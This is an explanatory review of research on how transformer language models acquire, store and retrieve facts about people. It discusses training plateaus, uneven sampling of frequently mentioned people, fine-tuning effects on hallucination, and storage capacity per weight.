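Huang and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, start from a model that already stores its facts as subject, relation and answer. They show the model several subjects with their answers and ask it to infer the relation and apply it to a new subject. For a one-layer transformer, they prove that the number of fine-tuning examples needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of stored facts, so a model with facts stored this way needs relatively few examples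 to learn to use them. This fits the idea that the added people help by improving storage during pretraining, but the proof assumes the organized storage and doesn't show how training on one group would produce it for another.

### Evidence from larger models

Models trained on ordinary text also differ in how easily a simple probe can read their facts. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) tested whether this difference predicts what the models can do after fine-tuning. It covered 70 relations, such as the continent a place is in, across eleven models with 2 billion to 27 billion weights.

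For each relation, they replaced the answers with arbitrary words. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on some of the new pairs, such as Paris and crab, without stating the rule, and then tested it on places left out of the fine-tuning data. To answer "crab" for Munich, the model has to use information it already has about where Munich is. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could predict the original answer from the activations at the subject's name.

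Relations with higher probe scores generalized much better, with a correlation across relations of 0.87 to 0.92 in every model. The model's ability to state the original facts predicted generalization less well. Its correlations were 0.63 to 0.74, and they fell to 0.40–0.58 after the researchers controlled for probe scores. In these models too, being able to state a fact is different from having it in a readable form at the name.

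The researchers also examined the models' mistakes. If a model gave Munich the label for Asia, for example, they checked whether the probe had also ranked Asia highly for Munich before fine-tuning. Of all the wrong answers, 21.5% were among the probe's top three for the same subject, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. For the pretrained model's own top three answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3% after shuffling. The link therefore holds for individual subjects, which makes it harder to explain by some relations being easier than others.

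The study is correlational, and it tests whether models can build new facts on old ones, not whether they can answer reworded questions. It also doesn't compare models trained with and without text about well-documented people. To check whether the pattern simply reflects fame, Mehri and Schütze counted how often each subject's name appears in a large public training corpus. After they controlled for this, the correlations were between 0.85 and 0.91. Name frequency therefore explains little of the link between readable facts and successful generalization.

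## How frequently mentioned people speed up learning about everyone

Zucchet and colleagues tracked language models during training and found a long period in which the models made almost no progress in learning facts about anyone. This period was shorter when the training data mentioned some people more often than others.

Their standard model has 44 million weights and trains on biographies of 64,000 invented people with six facts each. Unlike the little-documented people in the 2023 experiment, these people have no fixed biographies. Each time a person comes up, the program picks one of 20 sentence templates for each fact and shuffles the sentences. This allows about 46 billion versions per person, so in practice the model never trains on the same biography twice. A standard run includes only about 32 biographies per person, whereas the original run without added people repeated each biography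 about 540 times.

The researchers test whether the model knows a fact about a person by having it complete sentences from five templates it has never seen used for that person. The name always comes before the fact, and an answer counts as correct only if every token is right. They use this score in place of question answering because fine-tuning the model on questions at dozens of points during training would take too much computation.

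### Three phases of learning

In the first phase, which is very short, the model learns general statistics, such as which majors exist, but not who studied what. Its loss soon falls to about the lowest level possible without knowing anything about individuals. With 100 equally likely majors, that means giving each one a probability of 1%, for a loss (−log p) of about 4.6.

The model then stops improving, and its accuracy stays close to zero during this second phase, the plateau. In the third phase, the model begins to connect people with their own facts, and accuracy rises.

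Zucchet and colleagues saw the same three phases when they changed the learning rate, batch size and model size, up to 400 million weights. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) also saw a plateau when they trained a different model, with 160 million weights, on similar biographies.

Doubling the number of people makes the plateau last almost twice as long. One possible reason is that a model can't learn from a single biography which facts belong to a person. It may have to train on several versions of a person's biography before it can detect that the employer stays the same while the wording changes, and in a larger population those versions appear further apart.

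### A shared route from names to facts

During the plateau, the model also seems to be building a circuit, a set of weights that work together, for recalling facts. In a transformer, attention layers control how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers store much of the model's knowledge. Research on larger models suggests that they recall a fact in three steps. An early attention layer combines "Anya", "Briar" and "Forger" into a representation of one person. Feed-forward layers then retrieve facts about her. Finally, a late attention layer selects the fact needed to continue the sentence and moves it to the position where the model must produce it. The attention steps can be the same for everyone, even though the facts differ from person to person.

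Without the last step, the model learns inefficiently. When it gets Anya's employer wrong, the correction should mostly change how it processes her name. If its attention is spread over the whole sentence, much of the correction instead changes how it processes words like "works" and "for". Zucchet and colleagues therefore suspected that the plateau is the time the model needs to build this circuit.

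They tested the idea with a method they call attention patching. They trained a reference model and saved copies of it at different stages. Then they trained a new model from the same untrained weights, but replaced its attention patterns with those one of the saved copies produced for the same text. The new model still had to learn everything else.

The new model had no plateau when it used attention patterns from after the original model's plateau. Patterns from later in the plateau generally worked better than earlier ones. This suggests that the plateau was not only the time needed to memorize facts, because the new model's feed-forward layers started with no facts about anyone.

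Attention patterns from very early in training, after 500 or 1,000 steps, were worse than untrained ones. At that stage the model attends mainly to the words that indicate the type of fact, such as "majored in", and little to the name. Wang, Shang and colleagues suggest this happens because template words appear much more often than any particular name, so the model learns from them first. Their model's answers to each template were more alike during the plateau than after it, as expected if the model makes little use of the name during the plateau.

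The reference model had trained on the same people, so its attention patterns might contain some information about them. Another experiment gives more direct evidence that part of the learning carries over between people. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on eight groups of people, one group at a time. New groups became easier to learn until the learning rate got too low, but the model quickly forgot the old ones.

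Something similar happens with data that contain no language. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained models on 100,000 random strings of zeros and ones, showing some strings far more often than others. The models memorized rare strings later but needed fewer presentations of each. For a string a hundred times rarer, a 12-layer model needed about one twenty-fifth as many presentations. When the researchers replaced all the strings partway through training, accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had first risen.

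Nguyen and colleagues also combined attention weights from the end of training with feed-forward weights from before the switch. The combined model could partly reproduce the old strings, which the final model had forgotten. This suggests that the feed-forward layers stored the strings while the attention layers did the same job for both sets. Reproducing a string only shows that the model stored it, so the experiment can't show that the model would answer a question in new words.

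### Mentioning some people more often

If everyone's facts depend on the same circuit, the model could build it from a few people it meets often and then use it for the rest. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues numbered the people from 1 to N and drew person i with probability

p(i) = i^(−α) / (1^(−α) + 2^(−α) + … + N^(−α)).

Everyone is equally likely to appear when α is 0, and the frequencies follow the Zipf distribution when α is 1. With 64,000 people and an α of 0.7, the most frequent person would account for about 1.1% of all biographies. About four fifths of the people would appear less often than under equal sampling, and the rarest person would appear about 31% as often as under equal sampling, or about 9% as often if α were 1.

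The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the number of people. The researchers tried values in steps of 0.2, so the true optimum could be slightly outside this range. Higher values made the plateau longer again, probably because the model overfitted to the few people it saw constantly, learning about them in a way that didn't carry over to others.

The α that gave the best final result was higher when there were more people or fewer training steps, because the plateau then takes up a larger share of training and shortening it matters more. For a population small enough to learn quickly, equal sampling is at or near the best option.

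A simplified model helps explain why frequently mentioned people speed up learning. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a task in which only one of T tokens matters. At first, attention is spread evenly, so the stored weights get only a weak signal from the right token. Attention can't improve until those weights contain something useful, so learning plateaus. Once both have improved a little, they reinforce each other and learning speeds up.

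If one particular token appears in the important position again and again, the model can learn something about it even with poor attention. That is enough to start improving attention, which then helps with all the other tokens. In this model, the length of the plateau is proportional to

T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²),

where d is the number of dimensions that describe a token and p is the probability that the repeated token fills the important position. With d at 64, raising p from 0 to 0.35 makes the plateau about 2.9 times shorter. The speedup also appears on test data without any repetition. But Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues warn that this kind of repetition is "not a free lunch", because learning is slower in the long run and more realistic models can overfit.

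Uneven frequencies don't help with every task. Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million weights to say which of two countries is larger, and the models learned this fastest when all countries were about equally frequent. With natural frequencies, they first learned to pick the country mentioned more often. This shortcut works fairly well because large countries tend to get more mentions. A person's frequency in the invented biographies gives no clue to their birthday or employer, so there is no such shortcut to learn. (Chan and colleagues cite the biography experiments as showing that balanced data shorten the plateau, but the finding was the reverse.)

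### The cost to everyone else

Every extra biography of a frequently mentioned person replaces one about somebody else. In one of Zucchet and colleagues' settings, the program draws 4,000 of the 64,000 people eight times as often as the others. These 4,000 people have a total weight of 4,000 × 8 = 32,000, and the other 60,000 have a total weight of 60,000, so the frequent group makes up 32,000/92,000, or about 35%, of the training data. Each of the others has a probability of 1/92,000 instead of 1/64,000 and so appears about 30% less often.

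Over 8,000 steps of 128 biographies, the model reads about 11 biographies of each of these people, down from 16 under equal sampling. Its recall of them can still improve because, as Zucchet and colleagues argue, the final model doesn't retain what it read before the end of the plateau.

Suppose only readings after the plateau count, and all count equally. The model then learns more about the rarer people if the number of steps left after the plateau grows by more than 44%, since 92,000/64,000 is about 1.44. If equal sampling leaves 3,000 steps after the plateau, the frequent group has to shorten the plateau enough to leave more than about 4,300. If equal sampling already leaves 6,000 of the 8,000 steps, the model learns less about the rarer people even if the plateau disappears. Zucchet and colleagues describe this trade-off, in which imbalance shortens the plateau but slows down learning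 about the least frequent people afterwards.

Most of the results are averages over the whole population, which can hide a loss for one group. In the example, the frequent people make up only 6.25% of the population, so improvement on them alone can't raise average accuracy by more than 6.25 points, and any larger gain must include some of the others. With the power law, there is no clear line between the groups, and average accuracy could still rise while accuracy falls for the people mentioned least.

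Zucchet and colleagues do report separate scores for one run with the same proportions, in which they drew 8,000 of 128,000 people eight times as often as the rest. After 16,000 steps, the model answered correctly about the frequent people but got only about 50% right for the others. More training on the less frequent people alone raised their accuracy to nearly 70%, so the model had not run out of room for their facts. To tell whether the frequent group had helped or hindered learning about the others, we would need to compare the 50% with the model's accuracy on the same people under equal sampling.

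The disadvantage for rarely mentioned people also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 160 million weights to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people whose frequencies followed a power law. Accuracy on the most frequently mentioned people quickly became nearly perfect with all three optimizers they tried. Accuracy on rarely mentioned people lagged well behind with Adam, a very common optimizer, but much less with Muon, a newer one.

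Muon rescales each update to a weight matrix so that its independent directions have about the same strength, which keeps directions used mostly for frequent facts from dominating the update. Zucchet and colleagues used a version of Adam, so a different optimizer might have reduced the drawback they found. However, Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured only how far rare people fall behind frequent ones, not whether learning about frequent people helps a model learn about rare ones.

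### Starting with a small group

The trade-off exists because the same frequencies apply throughout training. Zucchet and colleagues avoided this trade-off with a warm-up schedule. The model first trains on a small part of the population, which gets it through the plateau sooner, and then on everyone equally. For example, it could spend the first 1,500 of 8,000 steps on 8,000 people and the rest on all 64,000.

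| Schedule | Readings per favored person | Readings per other person |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 16 | 16 |
| 4,000 people drawn eight times as often | 89 | 11 |
| Warm-up on 8,000 people for 1,500 steps | 37 | 13 |

People outside the warm-up group lose fewer readings than they do when one group is permanently favored. All 13 of their readings also come after the warm-up, when the circuit may already be in place.

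Warm-up gave better final results than the best power law, which did better than equal sampling. Permanently favoring one group helped about as much as the power law. The differences were largest when the population was large relative to the amount of training. The researchers chose the best settings for each method from a grid. The power law's grid included an α of 0, which is equal sampling, so the power law could hardly do worse than equal sampling. For warm-up with 128,000 people, the best settings were at the edge of the grid, so longer warm-ups on more people might have done better.

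The researchers also checked whether the model had benefited only from having fewer people to learn. They trained one model on just 83,000 of the people, and it got 97.72% of their facts right, which is 63.26% of the facts about all 128,000 people. The model with a warm-up reached 94.92% on the full population. The largest warm-up group tested had 32,000 people, so even if the model knew everything about that group, it must have known about 93% of the facts about everyone else. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a model trained on an uneven schedule can learn well about people who get no extra attention.

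It is less clear that warm-up works by building the recall circuit. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that starting with a small, repeated set of examples also speeds up learning on tasks like modular addition. They attribute this to chance imbalances in any small sample. Repetition reinforces the imbalances, and they suggest this changes how fast the different layers grow and can make later learning easier. Training first on a small set with random labels gave a similar speedup, so the examples didn't need to teach the model anything about the task.

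Warm-up on biographies may work partly in this way. But layer growth can't easily explain the attention patching result, because the new model in that experiment started with its original weights and received only attention patterns. Patching in attention from a model at the end of its warm-up would help distinguish the two explanations.

All the comparisons of sampling methods used the 44-million-weight model, and nearly all were single runs. The researchers repeated only the experiments on the basic three phases, using five random starting points, and found little variation. A single run is probably enough to establish a gap as large as 95% versus 63%, but not to choose between α values of 0.6 and 0.8. It is also unknown how a developer would choose a warm-up group for ordinary web text, which mixes facts about people with everything else a model has to learn.

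### How much of the 2023 result this explains

Zucchet and colleagues call their account a "partial explanation" of why the well-documented people helped in the original experiment. They suggest the effect may have been larger there because the model repeatedly read a single biography of each little-documented person, whereas in their own experiments everyone's text varies.

This difference changes how frequently mentioned people affect learning. When everyone's biographies vary, a model trained equally often on everyone still learns to recall facts from names, and frequently mentioned people only speed this up. But slower learning can't explain why the original models still failed after 1,350 passes over unchanged biographies. They apparently never learned to recall most facts from the name. Zucchet and colleagues' own models also needed shuffled sentences and at least some variety in wording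 to learn the facts well.

The well-documented people may not have appeared more often than the little-documented people in the original experiment. The plateau explanation fits well if they made up five sixths of the training text, but not if they made up one sixth. In that case, each of them appeared less often than a little-documented person, and their only advantage was that their biographies were more varied.

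Wang, Shang and colleagues' results also suggest that variety matters more than equal coverage. When tested on new wordings of the facts, their model with 160 million weights got 81.3% exactly right if each person had five biographies and 2.7% if each had one. When the number of biographies varied randomly from person to person, accuracy was 78.1%, almost as high as with five each. But very few people in that last population had only one biography, so the average is weak evidence of how well the model learned facts about those people.

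Both explanations could be right. Varied biographies may lead the model to form the circuit, and frequent mentions may help it form sooner. Tracking the original setup throughout training would show whether adding people shortens a plateau or ends one that would otherwise last indefinitely.

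## Why well-known facts make better question-answering examples

Well-known subjects can also help during fine-tuning, when the model has already stored most of its facts. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that models answered questions about lesser-known subjects better after fine-tuning on questions about well-known subjects than after fine-tuning on questions about lesser-known ones.

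In the experiment with invented people, it made little difference which group the fine-tuning questions were about. A simulation by Ghosal and colleagues may explain this. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language in which every subject, relation and answer is a single token and subject frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. For fine-tuning, they replaced each relation token with a new question marker, and the model had to learn to give the same answer after the marker as after the original token. All the facts in the questions had appeared in pretraining.

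Fine-tuning on the most frequent subjects gave about 10% better accuracy than fine-tuning on the least frequent. The gap appeared even when the model could complete every fact in its original form, so missing facts can't explain it. It grew when the researchers made the frequencies more unequal and shrank with longer pretraining. In the original experiment, each little-documented person's biography appeared at least about 90 times during training. That may have been enough to make the choice of questions unimportant, but many facts appear only a few times in the training of large models.

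### Fact salience and attention imbalance

To explain the gap, Ghosal and colleagues analyzed a transformer with one layer. Its input is a subject s, such as a person's name, followed by a question marker p, such as one that asks for an occupation. The model scores all possible answers with

Aₛ · Vφ(s) + Aₚ · Vφ(p)

and gives the answer with the highest score. Here φ turns a token into a fixed list of numbers, and V is the matrix in which the model stores its associations. Aₛ and Aₚ are the shares of attention on the name and on the question marker, and they add up to 1.

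Fact salience measures how strongly the model has stored a fact. For the right answer a, it is

S = φ(a)ᵀVφ(s),

which is the score that the name alone gives to that answer. The question marker is the same for everybody, so it can't identify anyone's occupation, and the model has to get this from the name. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, salience after one pass over the data is at least proportional to the number of times the fact appears.

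Attention imbalance means that the model attends too much to the question type and too little to the name. Suppose the question marker alone favors some wrong answer over the right one by a margin d. The model is then certain to answer wrongly if

Aₛ · S ≤ Aₚ · d.

Suppose a model is asked for a botanist's occupation, and the occupation marker favors "actor" with a margin of 1. If the salience of the botanist's occupation is 9, the name's share of attention has to fall to 10% before a wrong answer is certain. If the salience is 1.5, a fall to 40% is enough. In both cases V still contains the association between the name and "botanist", so the model has stored the fact but fails to extract it.

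### How one example affects every subject

During fine-tuning, the model adjusts its attention according to whether the name or the question marker was more useful for the current example. Let f be the probabilities that the model currently gives to all answers, so that φ(a) − f is the correction it needs. The usefulness of each token is

name relevance = (φ(a) − f)ᵀVφ(s)

question relevance = (φ(a) − f)ᵀVφ(p).

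The change in the attention weights is proportional to

(name relevance − question relevance) × (φ(s)φ(p)ᵀ − φ(p)φ(p)ᵀ).

Attention moves towards whichever is more relevant, the name or the question marker. The term φ(p)φ(p)ᵀ contains no name, so this part of the change affects every question with the same marker, whoever the question is about.

The actor Edwin Wallock is one of the obscure people in the researchers' data. If the model only weakly associates his name with "actor", the occupation marker is a better clue than his name, because actors are common among people with a recorded occupation. Fine-tuning on this example teaches the model to rely on the marker, which makes it more likely to call the botanist an actor too. Vanessa Angel is a much better-known actor, so her name is a good clue. Fine-tuning on her example moves attention towards names, including the botanist's.

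Training on weakly stored facts draws the model's attention away from names, and questions about such facts are the first it gets wrong when this happens. If this account is right, training on well-known examples should help most with questions about lesser-known subjects.

### Tests on models trained on real text

Ghosal and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model trained on ordinary text. They used only the questions from the PopQA dataset whose answer was "USA", "soccer" or "actor". PopQA gives each subject a popularity score based on Wikipedia, and they used it to split the questions into a more popular and a less popular half. Among the sports questions, Matty Blair was in the more popular half with a score of 50,643 and Patrick Edema was in the other with 46. The answer for both was soccer.

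The two halves had the same relations and the same answers. The test questions all had different answers from these, so a model that had only learned to repeat an answer such as "actor" would get none of them right. Accuracy was 20.1% without fine-tuning, 44.5% after fine-tuning on the popular half and 37.4% after fine-tuning on the unpopular half. Fine-tuning on the unpopular half still helped a lot, at least partly because fine-tuning teaches the model the format of the answers.

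On the most popular fifth of the test questions, fine-tuning on either half worked about equally well. The popular half's advantage grew when the researchers included less popular questions, as the theory predicts. If examples helped mainly with subjects of similar popularity, that advantage would have been biggest on popular questions. The model fine-tuned on the popular half also attended more to the subject's name in all but the first few layers.

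The researchers also used history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. They ranked the questions by how well the pretrained model predicted them, so "well-known" here means familiar to the model, whatever its training text contained. Llama-2-7B scored 61.4% after fine-tuning on the most familiar questions, 55.6% after the least familiar and 58.8% after all of them. The full set includes all the familiar questions, so adding the others must have lowered the score.

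A random half of the training questions worked nearly as well as the popular half on PopQA and on EntityQuestions, another dataset built from Wikidata. Apparently, including some well-known examples is enough to offset most of the damage from obscure ones. This fits the theory that each well-known example moves attention back towards names in general. A developer with an ordinary mixture of questions would gain only a little by removing the obscure ones.

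These results show cross-group transfer in models trained on real text, which the biography experiments could not do. But Ghosal and colleagues varied the pretraining data only in their simulation. Llama-2-7B had the same stored facts in every comparison, and only the questions it was later trained on changed, so these tests can't show whether pretraining on text about famous people had made facts about others easier to extract.

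### Unfamiliar facts and hallucination

Developers have long suspected that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know at all makes it hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements, because this trains it to give answers it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with PaLM 2, a Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

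They asked the model each question with ten different sets of example questions. A fact was "highly known" if the model's top answer was right every time and "maybe known" if it was right only sometimes. It was "weakly known" if the top answer was never right but randomly sampled answers sometimes were, and "unknown" if no answer was ever right. They then fine-tuned the model on equally large sets of each kind, and on one with the natural mixture of all four. The table shows accuracy at the best stopping point, usually within 5 to 10 passes over the data, and after 50 passes.

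| Fine-tuning examples | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Weakly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 8.5% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 12.9% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 17.2% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 12.2% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 14.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and most of the harm came once it had learned them. If k and u are the known and unknown examples learned so far, as shares of the training set, accuracy in percent was close to

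36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u.

When half the training examples were unknown to the model, training long enough to learn them lowered its score by about 4 points. At the best stopping point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference, because the model had learned few of them by then.

However, training on maybe-known facts worked better than training on the best-known ones, mainly because it improved accuracy on other maybe-known facts from 60.1% to 69.9%. This need not contradict the PopQA result. Llama-2-7B got only about a fifth of the PopQA test questions right before fine-tuning, so the popular half probably contained many facts that it got right only some of the time. The evidence for training only on facts the model already gets right every time is weaker than the evidence for training on popular subjects.

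### Is attention the cause?

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested the attention account on a newer model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. They pretrained it further on text about 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of them. When they replaced the birth-year questions with ones about people the model had never read about, its accuracy on the other half's birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Its accuracy on their death years fell only from 65.0% to 61.8%.

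The model's attention to names fell along with its accuracy. Even a few unknown birth years did serious damage if the training set contained no known ones, but little if it kept most of the known ones. This resembles the result with a random half of the questions. Putting known facts at the end of fine-tuning restored attention and most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than mixing the same facts in throughout. The harm spread mainly to questions with similar wording, even if they meant something different, as one would expect if the model had learned to rely on the words of the question.

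Attention to the name can't be the whole explanation. When Dang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the output of the attention layers, accuracy on a separate set of real-world questions recovered substantially, even though attention to the names in those questions fell further.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model of the same size on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other highly known facts rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

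They then repeated the training with parts of the model frozen. Training only the feed-forward layers did the same damage as ordinary fine-tuning. When they trained only the attention layers, the model kept 93% accuracy on the known facts but learned almost none of the unknown ones. If shifts in the attention weights were the main problem, training only those layers should have done more damage. The test is not decisive against Ghosal and colleagues, however. Half of the training examples were highly known, which should protect against attention imbalance. The test facts were also highly known, so they should be the hardest to disturb. Attention can also shift when its own weights are frozen, because it depends on activations from the feed-forward layers.

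Kaplan and colleagues attribute the damage to interference between similar names. They taught the model that invented places were in particular countries. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, like "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million such facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points for the name-like places and by no more than 4 for the codes. In their simplified account, learning a new fact changes the score of an answer y for an existing subject by

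η⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩,

where η is the learning rate, u_y and u_a represent the answer y and the new fact's answer a, and ū is the average over the answers the model currently predicts. The last factor measures the overlap between the representations of the new and the existing subject. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece, while learning the same about a random code hardly affects Milan.

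The two mechanisms could operate together. Interference explains why new facts damage old ones, while attention imbalance also applies to facts the model has stored only weakly. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2 by penalizing changes in the model's output probabilities, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

### Does the effect hold in newer models?

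Fine-tuning on unknown facts also harms newer models. Kaplan and colleagues found this in Llama 3.1 and a larger Qwen2.5, and Dang and colleagues found it in Qwen3 with 8 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. In Zucchet and colleagues' small models, fine-tuning on new people quickly lowered accuracy on people seen in pretraining.

Well-known examples are less certain to help with the least-known facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' main model, training only on highly known facts kept accuracy on maybe-known facts at about 60%, compared with 43% for a mixture that included unknown facts. For weakly known facts, the mixture did better. Accuracy stayed at about 14% with the mixture but fell from about 15% to 5% with only highly known examples. These facts made up only about 5% of the questions, so the estimate is rough, but the PaLM 2 results show the same pattern after 50 passes. Many facts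 about people with very little text about them are likely to be weakly known, so training only on famous examples could make a model worse at answering questions about those people.

Longer answers raise another difficulty, because a model can improve its accuracy by declining to answer. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 with 4 billion weights on general instructions and varied the share of factual claims in the training answers that the model already knew. They then asked it for biographies of 500 people. When the model already knew all the training claims, 51.8% of the claims in its biographies were correct, compared with 39.5% when it knew half. But the first model refused to describe 214 people and the second only 13, and the first made fewer correct claims in total (2,679, compared with 4,268). Much of the improvement came from saying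 less about people the model knew poorly, which avoids false statements but doesn't extract more facts from the model.

Refusals explain less of the result in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025). Mistral-7B's biographies were 54.9% correct after training on the openings of Wikipedia articles, and 76.6% correct after training on its own generated text, limited to claims that a probe of its activations rated as true. The model declined to answer about equally often in both cases, and its biographies were about equally long.

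None of these newer studies repeats the 2024 comparison of popular and unpopular examples with the same answers. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) does report results by popularity for six models with 3 to 14 billion weights, including two from the Qwen3 family, after training with rewards based on a text corpus. Accuracy on PopQA rose by an average of 12.3 points for the most popular quarter of subjects and 7.0 points for the least popular quarter. Further training can still improve these models' answers about obscure subjects, but the study didn't vary the popularity of the training examples, so it is unknown whether well-known examples caused the improvement.

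## How data about famous people can crowd out or distort facts about others

The evidence so far shows that text about well-documented people mostly helps, apart from slower learning about the people mentioned least often, but it can also do harm. A model has limited room for facts, and frequent facts may take up room that rare ones need. A model can also store a rare fact and still answer with a more frequent one about somebody else, which researchers call overshadowing.

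### How much a model can store

Researchers measure stored information in bits. One bit records the answer to a yes-or-no question, and recording one choice out of n equally likely ones takes log₂ n bits. Anya's birth city is one of 200, so it takes 7.6 bits. Her work city follows from her employer and takes none. The other five facts together take

log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 46.6 bits,

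and her pronoun adds one more, for a total of 47.6.

In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li used such biographies to estimate how many bits a model can store per weight. They trained models of up to about 500 million weights on as many as 10 million invented people or more, and calculated the number of bits learned as

N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂).

Here N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million) and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of facts. p₁ and p₂ are the model's average losses on a person's name and facts. If the model guesses the facts at random, e^p₂ equals S₀ and the second term is zero. If it gets every fact right with certainty, p₂ is zero and each person adds 47.6 bits.

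The 2023 experiment didn't test what happens when storage is scarce, because its model had far more weights than it needed. Models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact came up 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it came up 100 times. At 2 bits per weight, the facts about all 200,000 people in the experiment would need about 4.8 million weights, or 5.7 million with their names. At 1 bit, the facts and names would need 11.4 million. The model had 124 million, of which Allen-Zhu and Li would count 88 million, because the rest represent tokens that never occur in the biographies. At 2 bits per weight, the model would have run out of room at roughly 3.3 million people.

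More recent work supports the estimate or gives a higher one. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest model that could memorize a set of random facts perfectly when trained on each fact up to 40,000 times. For their six largest sets, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight. *How much can language models memorize?* (2026) gives about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-style models.

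Basareh and colleagues dispute that a model has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. Their smallest successful model for 49,920 facts had only 4,617 weights outside the embedding table, but the table itself had about 316,000 because every entity had its own token. Names in biographies are made from a fixed set of tokens, so a model trained on biographies may not be able to manage with so few weights outside the table. If it can, the 2023 model had even more unused capacity.

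It is less clear whether large models run out of room for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion weights could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata would take about 1 trillion weights and 100 passes over the data. Basareh and colleagues point out that accuracy in the study behind that second estimate was still improving after 100 passes, so fewer weights may be enough. Real models also need weights for grammar, code and everything else in their training text.

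### Which facts a small model drops

A model can fail to store facts even when it has enough room for them. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of invented people with ordinary web text. Their smaller model had 70 million weights, and the data included 320,000 people. If these people's facts carry about as much information as Anya's, they would fill only about an eighth of the model's capacity, assuming it can store 2 bits per weight.

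The model learned almost nothing about the people in the biographies when biographies made up 25% of the training text or less. Accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. For a model with 410 million weights, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, accuracy rose from near zero when biographies were 30% of the text to about 80% when they were 40%. Longer training hardly helped. With biographies at 20% of the text, the smaller model was trained on each one about 3,000 times, in new wordings, and its accuracy stayed near zero.

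Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack, where the most valuable items per unit of space go in first. Suppose a fact comes up with probability f. Using one bit of capacity on it lowers the model's average loss by f. The model could use the same bit to predict web text better. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as C + A × M^(−α), that bit would lower it by about Aα × M^(−α−1). The fact is worth storing only if

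f > Aα × M^(−α−1).

The threshold depends on how often a fact appears in the training text relative to everything else, which explains why extra training doesn't help. This dependence also limits what the 2023 experiment implies for real models. About 90 exposures were enough for a model to store a biography when the training text was all biographies, but thousands may not be enough when biographies are mixed with other text. Less than 0.1% of the training text for the OLMo 2 models comes from Wikipedia. However, much larger models have much lower thresholds.

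To test the formula, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 people into 100 groups that appeared with very different frequencies. For each of several model sizes, they went from the most frequent group to the rarest and found the first on which accuracy fell below 80%. The threshold frequency was inversely proportional to model size to the power of 1.15, close to the 1.28 they had predicted from the loss on web text. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. In three families of existing models, the popularity needed for good accuracy on PopQA also generally fell with size, but this evidence is looser because it relies on Wikipedia page views to measure popularity.

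Near the threshold, adding people to the training data can stop a model from learning almost all of what it would otherwise learn about the others. When Gu and colleagues kept 720,000 of the 1.28 million people, accuracy was 39.8%. When they kept 800,000 and gave biographies the same total share of the text, accuracy was near zero, although each person appeared only 10% less often. Everyone in these data was equally well documented, but text about famous people could have the same effect if the total amount of training text is fixed. If a fact appears 30% more often than the threshold, new text can take up to about 23% of that total before the model no longer learns the fact.

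Text about famous people doesn't necessarily take up much of a model's capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture in which one eighth of the text was about people whose biographies each appeared 100 times. When the other seven eighths repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, the models stored just as much about the first group as they did without the extra text. They stored up to 20 times less about that group when the seven eighths came from a pool of 100 million people, most of whom appeared rarely if at all.

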